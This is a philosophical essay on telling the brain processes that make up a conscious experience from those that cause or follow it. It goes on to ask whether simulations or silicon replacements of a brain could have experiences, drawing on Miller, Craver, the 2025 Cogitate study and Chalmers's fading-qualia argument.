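Neuroscientists don't yet have the causal theory that Searle hopes for. So far they have mostly looked for neural correlates, the brain processes that go with consciousness. In 2004 the neuroscientist Christof Koch defined the *neural correlate* of an experience as, roughly, the smallest set of brain events that is enough for that experience. Chalmers had already proposed a version in which the events only have to be enough "under conditions C", so someone who finds the correlate of seeing red doesn't have to claim that the same nerve cells would be enough by themselves in a dish.

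Brain events can be enough for an experience without being part of it. Suppose a doctor looks for the smallest set of events in the chest that is enough, in a healthy body, for a pulse at the wrist. She can leave out breathing, but she has to include the heart's contractions. They are therefore in the smallest set, although they cause the pulse and aren't part of it. Requiring the smallest set excludes events that make no difference, but not causes.

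### Before, during and after an experience

A woman in a scanner presses a button whenever she sees a faint flash. She sees it on some trials and misses it on others, so a researcher can compare her brain activity on the two kinds of trial. The comparison will pick up whatever goes with seeing the flash, including the cells that drew her attention to the right part of the screen a moment earlier and the cells that stored the flash in memory and prepared her finger to move.

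*The 'correlates' in neural correlates of consciousness* (De Graaf, Hsieh and Sack, 2012) therefore divides brain events that vary with an experience into prerequisites, substrates and consequences. Jaan Aru and colleagues independently drew nearly the same distinction that year, and called the substrate the neural correlate "proper". In the scanner, the shift of attention is a prerequisite for seeing, and the memory and the movement are consequences.

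Timing helps to separate the causes of an experience from what makes it up. Brain activity that begins a second before a flash of light can't be the experience of seeing it. But signals cross the visual areas of the brain in a few hundredths of a second, and later areas send signals back to earlier ones, so there is often no clear point where the causes stop and the experience begins.

### Two pictures and one experience

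When someone's left eye sees one picture and her right eye sees another, she usually sees the two pictures alternate every few seconds rather than a mixture. This is called *binocular rivalry*. Researchers like it because the experience changes while the pictures stay the same, so a cell whose firing changes with the experience can't just be responding to a change in the light.

In the 1980s and 1990s, Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues trained monkeys to pull levers to report what they saw. In an experiment that he and David Sheinberg published in 1997, a monkey held one lever while it saw a sunburst pattern and another while it saw a face, an animal or some other object. The researchers recorded from single cells while the monkey did this. To check that the monkeys were reporting accurately, they mixed in periods without rivalry, when the researchers knew which lever was correct.

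Across these experiments, roughly one cell in five followed the monkey's reports in V1 and V2, the first areas of the cortex to handle signals from the eyes. The proportion was around two in five in V4 and MT, which come later, and about nine in ten in the temporal areas that respond to whole objects and faces.

The recordings show that activity in the temporal areas follows what the monkey sees much more closely than activity in V1 does, but they don't establish that the experience happens in the temporal areas. They would look the same if the one cell in five that followed the monkey's reports in the early areas made up the experience, and the temporal cells then identified what the monkey was seeing. They would also look the same if the temporal cells helped to determine which picture the monkey saw, and the experience consisted of activity somewhere else. We also can't infer the cells'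 role from their share of an area, since a fifth of the cells in V1 is still a very large number. Some of the cells that followed the reports in V4 and MT even fired less when the monkey saw the picture they normally preferred.

Researchers can remove some of an experience's consequences by not asking people to report it. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues worked out what people were seeing during binocular rivalry from their eye movements and pupil size. When nobody had to press a button, the frontal activity that had accompanied each switch in what they saw largely disappeared, which suggests that it had more to do with reporting than with seeing. But in 2022 Vishal Kapoor and colleagues recorded directly from cells in monkeys' prefrontal cortex, and could tell from those cells which pattern an animal was seeing without any report. This doesn't show that the cells were part of the experience,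 because a monkey with nothing to report may still notice and remember what it sees, and the cells' activity may reflect that instead.

### Taking blocks out of a tower

Steven Miller of Monash University in Australia has been writing about this difficulty since 2001. In *On the correlation/constitution distinction problem (and other hard problems)* (2007), he argued that even with a complete record of every correlate, in real time and from every instrument, we could not tell which correlates make up the experience and which merely accompany it. Recording shows which brain events vary with an experience, but to learn more, an experimenter has to interfere with those events.

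In *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, Miller (2014) imagines a tool that could switch any group of nerve cells off and on again without harming the rest. The closest existing technique is optogenetics, in which researchers make chosen cells sensitive to light and then control them with flashes. They have used it in mice and flies, but using it this way safely in people is a long way off.

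If an experimenter switches off a group of cells and an experience disappears, the cells may have been part of what made up the experience, or they may only have supplied signals to other cells that were. If the experience stays, the cells may have had nothing to do with it, or they may have been part of it without being needed, just as a singer in a choir of sixty is part of the singing even if the audience hears no difference when she stops.

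Miller compares the experimenter to someone playing Jenga, a game in which players pull wooden blocks out of a tower until it falls. The standing tower represents an experience, and each block represents a correlate of it. Before the game begins, the experimenter has thrown out every correlate whose link with the experience is loose, or whose timing or known function shows that it isn't part of the experience. Miller imagines that the remaining blocks have colours that the experimenter can't see. Yellow blocks lead up to the experience, red ones make it up, and blue ones follow from it.

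She takes out one block after another until removing any more would bring the tower down. The remaining blocks are the smallest set that is enough to keep it standing, so she has found the neural correlate. Miller thinks this would be a major achievement, but she still wouldn't know which blocks were red and which were yellow. Some of the blocks left in the tower may be yellow, because the red ones needed their signals. Some of the blocks on the table may be red, because the experience had more of them than it needed. The neural correlate can therefore include events that aren't part of the experience and leave out some that are. Removing the blocks in a different order might also have left her with a different set.

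The philosopher Jakob Hohwy suggested to Miller that the spare red blocks don't matter, because if the experience stays exactly the same without them, calling them part of it is a "difference-without-a-difference". Miller replies that the spares matter to the science even though they don't change the experience, since researchers will want to know how many there are and why the brain has them.

Who is right depends on what one wants to know. Someone who wants to build a physical copy of a brain in pain could leave out the spares without losing anything, so Hohwy is right for that purpose. But someone who holds that a particular pain *is* a particular brain process can't say which process it is without knowing whether the spares are part of it.

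Supporters of integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, would deny that there are any spares. They hold that an experience depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a single whole. Silent cells that could have fired count as much as cells that are firing. Removing anything from the right set of cells must therefore change the experience, at least slightly. Miller points out that one could in principle test this by finding the set, removing something and checking whether the experience stays the same. This would be difficult to check because a person might not notice a very slight change in what she sees.

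### Switching cells on

If you close your eyes and press gently on the side of one of them, you will see a patch of light because the pressure makes cells in the retina fire. Few people would conclude that the experience is in the retina, because the retina sends signals to the brain and the experience might depend only on what happens there. The same doubt applies when an experimenter switches on any group of brain cells and an experience appears. Those cells may make up the experience, or they may only trigger other cells that do.

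Miller used to think that combining the two methods would not help. He changed his mind after working out the comparison with Jenga, and now proposes playing the game in reverse. The experimenter leaves alone whatever keeps the person conscious in general, but switches off all the correlates of one experience and the rest of the causal chain that normally leads to it. She then switches on one group of correlates at a time. If the experience appears, the active group can't have caused it by triggering the others, because the others are off. Miller considers this the strongest possible evidence that a group is part of what makes up the experience.

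It would still not give her a complete list. Once the experience has appeared, switching on more cells will change nothing, whether they are spare red blocks or yellow and blue ones that were never part of the experience. Either of two groups may also be enough by itself, although in everyday life both are active and part of the experience.

Miller also admits that a group might fail the test only because it needs working connections to its neighbours. The opposite error could occur if the brain reorganised itself so that cells which normally only accompany an experience came to constitute it. He thinks this is very unlikely to happen immediately, because known reorganisations of this kind take days or weeks.

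Another weakness of the method is that someone has to find out whether the experience has appeared. The person can report it only by using cells involved in noticing, remembering and speaking, and some of these may be among the correlates that the experimenter has switched off. If the experimenter leaves them on so that the person can answer, she can't rule out that they are part of the experience. Eye movements could replace speech in some experiments, but they also depend on cells that may be part of the visual experience.

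Real stimulation experiments are much cruder. In a well-known series, a monkey judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting while researchers passed a small current through area MT. Stimulating perhaps a few hundred cells was enough to bias the animal's answer. Miller warns against inferring that so few cells make up the experience of movement. The dots were hard to judge, so a few hundred cells could have tipped the answer even if many more were involved, just as a few hundred voters can decide a close election in a city of a million.

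### Ruling areas out by what they represent

Kozuch and Kriegel instead start by assuming that the neural basis of an experience has to represent whatever the experience is of. For example, brain activity that represents a horizontal line could not be the basis of seeing a vertical one.

Many researchers look for matches between experiences and brain activity. In 1998 Frank Tong and colleagues showed a face to one of people's eyes and a house to the other. Activity rose in a brain area that specialises in faces when people saw the face, and in one that specialises in places when they saw the house. Kozuch and Kriegel regard this as weak evidence that the face area is the basis of seeing a face, because some other area might match the experience just as well and be the real basis.

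They think a *mismatch* is much more informative. Their example is an experiment by Semir Zeki, who showed monkeys a patchwork of coloured rectangles, first in white light and then in coloured light, such as red. A tan rectangle still looks tan in red light to people, and presumably to monkeys, because the visual system corrects for the lighting. But cells in V1 that prefer red fired more when the light turned red, even if they were responding to the tan rectangle. If those cells represent red while the monkey sees tan, V1 is not the basis of the monkey's colour experience. By collecting mismatches, researchers could eliminate candidate areas until only one was left. This proposal is more practical than Miller's because it needs no imaginary switches.

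Although Zeki's result counts against the view that V1 is the whole basis of colour experience, it doesn't rule out V1 being part of that basis. V1 might represent the wrong colour by itself and still be one part of a larger process that represents the right one. In the same way, each cylinder of the humming engine fired less often than the whole engine, yet its firing was part of the engine's. Zeki also noted that other cells in V1 might follow the colours we see.

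In *The neural correlates of consciousness* (2015), Hohwy and the philosopher Tim Bayne begin by separating the correlates that matter most to a science of consciousness from peripheral ones. In *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, they and Colin Klein later argued for giving up the search for correlates altogether. They object that the search relies on a "Lite-Brite" model, named after a toy in which children make pictures by pushing coloured pegs into a lit board. On this model, an experience consists of separate elements, each with its own piece of brain activity. They would rather look for "difference makers", meaning whatever in the brain alters experience when it changes.

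Looking for what makes a difference to an experience avoids assuming that the experience is the sum of simpler ones. That assumption may well be false, since seeing a red ball roll may not be just seeing red, round and rolling added together. Finding the difference makers would also tell a doctor what she needs to know to relieve someone's pain. But a cause of pain makes a difference to it just as a constituent does, so finding the difference makers would not tell us which of them the pain consists of.

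### The 2025 test of two theories

In April 2025 *Nature* published the largest attempt so far to test two theories of consciousness against each other. The theories were integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory, whose best-known supporter is Stanislas Dehaene. According to the workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it across a wide network, including the prefrontal cortex, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it.

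Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the experiment and their predictions, and laboratories with no stake in the outcome ran the experiment. The collaboration called itself the Cogitate Consortium. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button for a few target pictures. The researchers measured blood flow in some participants' brains with an MRI scanner and the magnetic fields of other participants' brains with sensors around the head. In a third group, made up of epilepsy patients, they recorded from electrodes that were already inside the skull for medical reasons.

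- *Where the information is.* Workspace theorists expected to find information about what people saw in the prefrontal cortex. The researchers did find information there about the type of picture, such as whether it was a face or an object, but not about which way a face was turned, although people could see this perfectly well. Areas at the back of the brain carried both.
- *How long the activity lasts.* Integrated information theorists expected activity at the back to last as long as the picture did, and it did so in some areas. Workspace theorists expected a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was mostly missing.
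- *Which areas work in step.* Integrated information theorists expected areas at the back to stay synchronised with one another for as long as the picture was visible. The researchers did not find this. They did find some synchrony between frontal and early visual areas, which suits the workspace theory better.

Both theories were therefore right about some things and wrong about some important ones. The results are better evidence than either side had produced alone, because the theorists had said beforehand what would count against their theories. But the experiment had limits even as a search for correlates. All the pictures were easy to see, so the researchers couldn't compare seeing a picture with failing to see the same picture.

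The results are even weaker evidence about what makes up an experience. Activity that lasts as long as the picture is in view might be the experience, but cells in the retina also keep responding for that long. Information about faces in the prefrontal cortex might be part of seeing a face, or it might be what lets people decide whether to press the button.

Both theories are also usually claims about what experience *is*. A dualist could accept either account of the brain but hold that broadcasting, or the right kind of integration, causes experience by a law of nature. She would predict the same instrument readings as someone who thinks the brain process is the experience. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Consciousness and the Overton window of science, Part IV*, says that rival groups of scientists disagree deeply about metaphysics and that we shouldn't expect neuroscientific evidence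 to resolve the disagreement.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

Biologists can often tell the parts of a mechanism from its causes and by-products without much metaphysics. In 2007 Carl Craver tried to explain how. According to his test of *mutual manipulability*, a part of a system belongs to the mechanism of a phenomenon if changing what the part does changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes what the part does.

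For example, a rat can learn its way around a maze, but it gets lost if a researcher damages its hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. If she leaves the hippocampus intact and sets the rat running through the maze, cells in the hippocampus fire. So the hippocampus passes the test in both directions. Blood flow in the brain rises during a mental task, but Craver argues that preventing the rise would not stop anyone from performing the task, so it passes in only one direction.

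The philosophers Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini think that half of this test is impossible to carry out. Craver borrowed his idea of "changing" from James Woodward's theory of causation, which says that to find out whether A affects B, one has to change A in a way that affects B only through A. For example, a researcher testing whether a falling barometer causes storms has to push the needle down herself, because a drop in air pressure would affect both the needle and the weather.

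Nobody can change a whole and, only through that change, alter its parts. A conductor can't make the sopranos sing up by first making the choir louder, because he can make the choir louder only by doing something to its singers. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, put the objection this way: anything that changes the whole also changes some of its parts by a route that doesn't go through the whole. The argument assumes that the whole's activity can't be reduced to that of its parts and that constitution isn't a kind of causation, both of which Craver accepted. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, calls such interventions "fat-handed" because they change the whole and some of its parts at once.

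*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a blog post, argues that something must be wrong with the objection, because scientists do these experiments all the time. They actually act on the input to a system and observe the parts, or act on a part and observe the output. Craver now says much the same. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) replaces the original test with "matched interlevel experiments". In its example, a tiny roundworm backs away when someone touches it on the head. The phenomenon starts with the touch and ends with the backward movement. To show that a certain nerve cell is part of the mechanism, a researcher needs four results.

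1. She touches the worm while blocking the cell, and the worm fails to back up normally.
2. She stimulates the cell without touching the worm, and the worm backs up.
3. She touches the worm without interfering, and the cell fires.
4. The cell's activity in the experiments where she interferes is of the same kind, and in the same range, as its activity when she only touches the worm.

The researcher can do all this without acting on the whole process by itself. They act either on the touch, which comes before the process, or on the cell, which is inside it. The cell is part of the mechanism because it lies causally between the touch and the movement.

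Passing the new test shows that something is a part, but failing it doesn't show that it isn't. As with the spare red blocks, removing one of a person's two kidneys makes little difference because the other takes over, yet both are parts of the mechanism that regulates the concentration of her blood.

Baumgartner and Casini argue that the repair gives up what made the first test attractive. Touching the worm changes only whether it backs up on that occasion. Changing the phenomenon itself, which is how the worm responds to touch, would require rewiring its nervous system. And if being a part just means lying on the causal path, then explaining something by its parts is just another way of explaining it by its causes. They instead favour what they call the No De-Coupling theory. Roughly, if researchers can't find a way to change the whole without changing certain parts, the best explanation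 is that those parts constitute it. Kistler argues in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* that the 2021 test and another recent proposal each give only some of the information that a full model of a mechanism needs.

### Changing a pain

In 1997 Pierre Rainville and colleagues asked people to hold a hand in painfully hot water (47 °C) while a hypnotist suggested that the pain was either more or less unpleasant. The water temperature stayed the same, but people's ratings of how unpleasant the pain felt went up and down, and so did activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the middle of the brain.

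The hypnotist's words reached the people's ears and changed their brains before they changed how anything felt, so hypnosis doesn't let us change a pain directly and see what happens to the brain. Aspirin, distraction, sugar pills and a kick on the shin also change the brain before they change how anything feels. Every known way of changing an experience also changes the brain, and no one has found a way to change the experience first.

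By Craver's original test, activity in the cingulate cortex might well count as part of the mechanism of pain, if stimulating or suppressing it also changed how much something hurt. Baumgartner and Casini's No De-Coupling theory seems to support constitution even more strongly, since no one has ever separated pains from brain events. But a naturalistic dualist doesn't expect anyone to separate them either. The theory can't rule out her view, because it describes how a phenomenon depends on *its own parts*, and she denies that brain events are parts of a pain.

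The 2021 test has a different difficulty, which is deciding where the process starts and ends. Suppose it starts when the hand goes into the hot water and ends when the person says "That hurts". Everything in between then counts as part of the mechanism, including nerves in the arm and muscles in the tongue. This is reasonable if the phenomenon is complaining about hot water, but it includes too much if the phenomenon is the pain, because people can feel pain in a hand they have lost and can be in pain without speaking. To get a better answer, the researcher would have to start and end the process where the pain does, and she doesn't know where in the brain those points are.

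The experimenter also doesn't know whether the pain occurs between the two ends of the path at all. The cells along the path make up the pain if it is the process between those ends, but they cause it if it is a further effect of that process. Stimulating or blocking the cells would give her the same results in either case.

Miller's reverse game has the same problem. He sorts brain events into those that lead up to an experience, those that make it up and those that follow it. A naturalistic dualist would say that no brain events are of the second kind. On her view, the group of cells that brings the experience back when everything else is off is the last step leading up to it, and causes it by a law of nature without any other brain event in between. Miller's method could show that a group of cells is the nearest thing in the brain to an experience. That would be a great deal to learn,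 but it wouldn't justify the further claim that the group makes up the experience.

### Choosing between theories that predict the same results

Kozuch and Kriegel accept that identity, constitution and causation may well make the same predictions about which experiences go with which brain events. In that case, they suggest comparing the three as scientists compare any theories that fit the data equally well.

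Smart accepted the identity view because it is the most economical. The causal view is the most cautious, because it commits us to the least. Kozuch and Kriegel give more weight to how well each view fits the rest of what we know. Water, lightning and digestion all seem to be identical to, or made up of, smaller physical things and their activities. If experience were a separate effect of such activities, it would be the only exception.

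This is a better argument than the appeal to economy alone, and it favours identity or constitution. But the dualist already thinks experience is an exception to the pattern, for the kind of reason Kripke gave. Kozuch and Kriegel have some sympathy with the view that economy and unity make a theory more convenient but no more likely to be true. If that view is correct, there may be no reason to believe one of the three rather than the others.

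The difficulty of telling what makes up an experience from what causes it isn't evidence for dualism. Miller (2007) argued that a permanent limit on what we can find out about consciousness would not threaten physicalism. This seems right, since a pain could be a brain process even if nobody could ever prove it. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, likewise separates the worry that consciousness might continue to *seem* mysterious from the worry that our limited access to it makes it hard to decide between theories.

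That limited access would matter even if an experimenter found the one case that could show a pain and its brain process to be distinct, a man who had the process without the pain. His brain would be doing everything it does when he is in pain, including whatever normally makes him complain, so he would say that it hurt and the experimenter would record that he was in pain. If he said instead that he felt nothing, something in his brain must have gone differently, and she would conclude that part of the process was missing.

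## When a model of a thing is also a case of it

Studying living people may never tell us whether a pain is a brain process or an effect of one. Another approach could be to build a model of the process and ask whether the model is in pain. The answer depends on the kind of model as well as on what pain is, which is easier to see with simpler models.

### Waves in a tank and money in a pipe

Naval engineers test the design of a ship by towing a small hull through a long tank of water while a paddle at one end makes waves. In deep water a wave travels at a speed of

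v = √(g × L / 2π)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the distance from one crest to the next. If everything in the tank is 25 times smaller than at sea, the waves travel at a fifth of the speed, and the engineers allow for this when they scale up their results. They also have to watch for surface tension, which hardly affects a wave 100 metres long but does affect a ripple of a centimetre or two.

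A wave tank is a model of the sea, and the waves in it are real waves because, like waves at sea, they are disturbances of a liquid's surface that gravity pulls flat again. But the tank isn't a case of everything it models. An engineer can use it to test how a ship would handle a North Atlantic gale, even though there is no wind in the building.

In 1949 the New Zealand economist Bill Phillips demonstrated a hydraulic model of the British economy at the London School of Economics. Coloured water stood for money and ran through transparent tanks and pipes. Taxes and savings drained water from the stream that represented national income, and government spending and investment returned some of it. An operator could adjust a valve to see what a tax cut would do.

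This machine has real flows of water but contains no economy, since the water isn't money and nobody earns or owes anything. Still, when the operator changes one flow, the others respond, and the levels in the tanks rise or fall until they reach a new balance. The machine itself really does settle in this way, and if Phillips was right about how spending, saving and income affect one another, so does the economy.

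A model of something is also a case of it only if it has whatever makes something that kind of thing, which is a separate matter from how accurate the model is. A child who stirs her bathwater makes a real whirlpool, even though it is a poor model of the tidal whirlpools off Norway. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, gives the opposite example of the equation x² + y² = r², which describes a circle perfectly but isn't round.

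### Storms and calculators

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle argued that running the right program isn't enough for understanding. He pointed out that nobody thinks a computer simulation of a rainstorm will get us wet, and asked why anyone should think a computer simulation of understanding really understands.

Harnad gives a fuller version with planets. A computer that simulates the solar system has the causes and effects of computer hardware, such as voltages switching transistors on and off. But nothing in it is in orbit, and nothing in it pulls on anything else as the sun pulls on the Earth. A virtual reality headset could make it look as if planets were moving, but taking the headset off would show that they weren't there. Harnad accepts that scientists can simulate almost any process closely enough to explain how it works, but explaining a process doesn't require reproducing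 it.

Some simulations do what they simulate. Suppose a phone perfectly simulates an old pocket calculator. When someone types 7 × 8, the phone has to show the answer, 56, to show what the calculator would display. The simulated calculator has no plastic case or battery, but it calculates. A simulated chess player also plays chess and can beat people.

People who argue about simulated minds tend to collect examples that suit them. Those who doubt that a simulation could have experiences mention aircraft, gravity and kidneys. A simulated airliner takes nobody to America, and a simulated black hole doesn't swallow the computer. They add that most things are like this, so they aren't asking for an exception when they say the same of experience. Their opponents mention calculators and chess programs, and often ask what could be missing from a simulated person who says everything the real one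 says. (The example of the laptop's transistors showed that something could be.)

Counting examples doesn't help much in deciding whether experience is more like wetness or more like calculation. Most properties don't survive simulation, but most properties aren't mental either. If we count only what minds do, such as adding up a bill, remembering a phone number or choosing a move at chess, many more of the examples survive. But we can define each of these tasks by its result, and pain doesn't seem to be a task. We need to know why some properties survive simulation and others don't.

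### Properties that depend only on organisation

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, asks which properties of a system would survive any change that kept the pattern of causes and effects among its parts. Such changes include moving, stretching or squashing the system, and replacing small parts with others that do the same local job. The links between parts can also be replaced, as when an engineer swaps a mechanical link in a telephone exchange for an electrical one. The properties that survive are organisational, like the firing order of an engine, and Chalmers calls them organisational invariants.

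Most properties depend on more than a thing's pattern of causes. If someone moves an aeroplane from the sky to the ground and keeps that pattern intact, it is no longer flying. If someone replaces a stomach bit by bit with pieces of metal that affect one another in the same pattern, it will eventually stop breaking down food. A tube of toothpaste stops being one if someone squeezes it into a ball or fills it with peanut butter. Adding depends only on the pattern, so people can do it with beads, gears or transistors.

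Chalmers then argues that a program can completely specify a pattern of this kind. The program lists the parts, the possible states of each part, and how each part's next state depends on the present states of all the parts. Imagine three lamps, each of which will be on at the next step if exactly one of the other two is on now, and off otherwise. If only lamp A is on at the start, B and C will come on, A will go off, and nothing will change after that. Three buckets, each either full or empty, would go through the same steps if they followed the same rule. The list for a brain would be enormously longer, but Chalmers thinks one exists as long as each part has only a finite number of states that affect the others.

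A computer running such a program has parts of its own that affect one another. According to Chalmers, a well-designed simulation therefore has the same pattern of causes and effects as the system it simulates. He argues that it actually has that system's organisational properties, but only represents its other properties. A hurricane has to involve wind and air, so a simulated hurricane isn't a hurricane. Chalmers thinks people who raise the example of storms have overlooked this distinction.

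This explains the sorting of the examples very well. It also explains why Phillips's machine really settled but had no economy in it.

To apply this idea to minds, Chalmers divides mental properties into two groups. He thinks that a causal role defines states such as believing and learning, so they are organisational by definition, except where they depend on the surroundings. For example, a person can know that it is raining only if it is raining. He doesn't think a causal role defines how a pain feels, so he needs a separate argument to show that experience is organisational too.

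He is a naturalistic dualist who wants to establish that the law connecting brains with experiences depends on the brain's organisation and not on its material. If he is right, a functional copy of a woman in pain would also be in pain, even though, on his view, her pain is distinct from the process that the copy reproduces.

### Swapping nerve cells for chips

The argument comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" is a philosopher's word for the ways experiences feel.

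In one thought experiment, a woman is at a basketball game with shouting fans around her, players in bright red and yellow, and a throbbing headache. A surgeon replaces one of her nerve cells with a silicon chip. Converters turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip works out what the cell would have done, and other converters turn the result back into signals that the neighbouring cells can use. Next the surgeon replaces one of those neighbours and removes the converters between the two chips, which can now communicate directly. The surgeon continues until no nerve cells remain.

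1. Suppose that the final system, which has only chips for a brain, has no experiences.
2. Each chip does exactly what its cell would have done, so every system in the series has the same pattern of causes and effects as the woman, and says the same things.
3. The woman has vivid experiences and the final system has none. So at some point in the series experience either vanishes suddenly or fades away.
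4. It doesn't vanish suddenly. If it did, replacing one cell, or even a few molecules in one cell, could wipe out a whole field of experience, and no known basic law of nature has jumps like that.
5. If it fades, then some system in the middle has only faint experiences but judges that they are vivid.
6. A rational being that is paying attention can't be so badly wrong about its own experiences.
7. So experience doesn't fade, and the supposition in line 1 is false.

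Chalmers calls the system in the middle Joe. Joe admires the bright red shirts but sees something more like a dull pink. He complains of a throbbing headache when he has only a slight twinge. Nothing is wrong with his reasoning, because it works just as the woman's did.

Chalmers allows that there could be cases halfway between having experiences and having none, so his argument differs from the similar-looking one that takes grains from a heap of sand one at a time to prove that a single grain is a heap. He objects to what those halfway cases would be like. He also admits that Joe is logically possible, and offers the argument as a reason to find one view more plausible than another rather than as a proof.

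Even if it works, it shows only that the chips would have experiences of some kind. They might see blue where the woman saw red. Chalmers therefore adds a second thought experiment. If the surgeon replaces the brain a tenth at a time and the colour ends up as blue, at least one of the ten stages must make a noticeable difference. For that stage, the surgeon installs the chips alongside the cells, with a switch between them. As the surgeon flips the switch back and forth, the shirts the woman sees turn from red towards blue and back. The woman notices nothing, because everything she is disposed to think, say or do stays the same. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the case of Joe.

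### What a chip would have to do

One objection is that no chip could do everything a nerve cell does. Besides passing on electrical pulses, nerve cells release chemicals that drift well beyond their neighbours, and they grow new connections and lose old ones. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to digital consciousness, describes an objection to the "Neuron Doctrine", the assumption that electrical pulses are the only brain activity we need to explain thinking and consciousness. It also notes that a perfect silicon duplicate of a person may be impossible. For example, a silicon being in oxygen-rich air would breathe out silicon dioxide, the main ingredient of most sand, where we breathe out carbon dioxide.

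If the extra activity affects what the rest of the brain does, the surgeon's chips have to reproduce it. Similarly, Chalmers says she must replace the glia, the cells that surround and support nerve cells, if they matter. If no chip can do all of this, he replies, then a functional copy in silicon can't exist, and his principle is only about functional copies.

That reply saves the principle but makes it less interesting. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen points out that the principle is consistent with a world in which the laws of nature allow only nerve cells, glia and the like to have the organisation that consciousness requires. Every functional copy of a conscious brain would then be conscious, but nobody could make one out of anything much different from a brain.

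Chalmers requires the surgeon to copy only enough detail to fix how the system behaves and how it would behave in other circumstances. If some of the chemistry in a cell makes no difference to that behavior, a chip could leave it out and still count as a replacement. Someone who thinks this chemistry makes a headache hurt has to find fault with another part of the argument.

### Judging that nothing has changed

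The argument is most likely to fail at line 6. People are usually right about whether they have a splitting headache or a slight one, at least when they are thinking clearly, but we know this only about people with brains of living cells. Line 1 supposes that living cells make the difference. If they do, chips can produce judgements about pain without producing pain, and we should expect someone whose brain is half chips to keep making the same judgements as her pain fades. Anyone who wouldn't trust the final system's complaint of a headache has no obvious reason to trust Joe's.

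Harnad says that the systems in Chalmers's thought experiment report no change simply because Chalmers stipulates that they all behave alike. For all the argument shows, the switch could turn experience off completely while the woman's voice went on saying that she felt fine. Harnad doesn't claim that this could really happen, only that a stipulation about behaviour can't rule it out.

This is slightly unfair, since Chalmers doesn't rely on the stipulation alone. He also defends the premise that a rational being couldn't be so wrong. Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see, which looks like a counterexample. Chalmers replies that these patients' way of forming beliefs is damaged, while Joe's beliefs form as they should. But "as they should" here means "as they did when he had nerve cells", and the two sides disagree about whether that is still enough to keep his beliefs in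 line with his experiences.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, questions the premise in the case of the switch. If part of the back of the brain changes but still sends the front exactly the same signals, he finds it not at all absurd that introspection would miss a real change in experience, because if introspection happens in the front of the brain, it would receive no information about the change.

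Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient does notice. The doctors hold up something red, and she wants to scream that she is going blind, but she hears her own voice say calmly that she sees a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in her brain could be this new horror. The remaining nerve cells are doing just what they did when she was enjoying the game, and Searle surely doesn't attribute the horror to the chips. This seems a good answer to Searle, but it also gives some help to Chalmers's other critics, because it explains why Joe's judgements would stay the same if his experiences did fade.

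Chalmers's best reply is that if experience could change without our being able to notice, it might be changing now. The molecules in our brains are constantly replaced and rearranged while the cells keep functioning as before. If experience depends on the material as well as the function, perhaps the colours we see switch from one minute to the next. Chalmers thinks function is the only principled place to draw a line.

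Someone who thinks that living cells matter can draw the line elsewhere, though. A cell that replaces a worn-out protein is still a living cell, so this view gives no reason to expect the colours to change. The critic therefore doesn't have to doubt her own experiences, though she has to accept that a very unusual patient could make a very unusual mistake. That counts slightly against her view, but nobody has ever met a patient like Joe, so it is hard to be confident about what he could get wrong.

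### From chips to software

At the end of the operation, a chip has replaced each of the woman's nerve cells, and each chip is linked to the chips that replaced that cell's neighbours. That makes her brain a functional copy. An ordinary computer that simulated her brain would be arranged differently. It would store a set of numbers for each cell, and a processor would fetch some of them, calculate new ones and store the results, so the stored numbers would affect one another only through the processor.

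*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) tries to extend the argument to this case. In its scenario, microscopic robots study each nerve cell, map its connections and work out a digital equivalent. A program running elsewhere then does the cell's job, and the robot only handles communication. When two neighbouring cells are both in the program, the connection between them is too, and eventually the program contains the whole brain.

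The argument targets integrated information theory. Its supporters say that an ordinary computer's hardware has the wrong physical structure for consciousness, whatever program it runs, which implies that the patient's experience would fade. In the paper's thought experiment, the patient herself supports the theory. Since the robots never alter her behaviour, she would presumably keep defending it, and insisting that she was conscious, to the end.

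Chalmers reaches much the same conclusion by a different argument. Suppose that tiny people replace the woman's nerve cells, each following instructions about when to signal to the others. Each person then takes over the work of several cells and keeps written records, until one person is doing everything and the state of the brain exists only as marks on paper. This last worker has the same role as a computer's processor. Chalmers says that if the same pattern of causes holds among the marks, the system as a whole will have the woman's experiences, although the worker won't.

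Someone could accept the argument about chips without extending it to a shared processor. Replacing a nerve cell with a chip leaves all the links in place, while a shared processor sends every effect through the same place. Chalmers thinks the causal pattern survives this change, because a change in one stored number still reliably leads to a change in another. A supporter of integrated information theory thinks it doesn't, even though the patient says all the same things. They disagree about whether the two systems have the same organisation, so the principle that experience depends on organisation can't settle the matter. To apply that principle, we first have to know what it takes for a machine to run a computation.

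A simulation can also differ from a brain in speed. A replacement for one nerve cell has to keep up with the cells around it, or the brain will stop working normally, but a simulation of the whole brain can run at any speed. If a single processor took a millionth of a second to update each of the brain's 86 billion or so nerve cells, it would need about a day to move the simulation forward by one step. The argument covers a simulation this slow only if we add another series of cases, in which the program runs more and more slowly after it has taken over the whole brain. Chalmers could say that we have no reason to think experience would fade along this series, because the system makes the same judgements at every speed. But if experience depends on speed, as the pitch of an engine does, the judgements wouldn't reveal that either.

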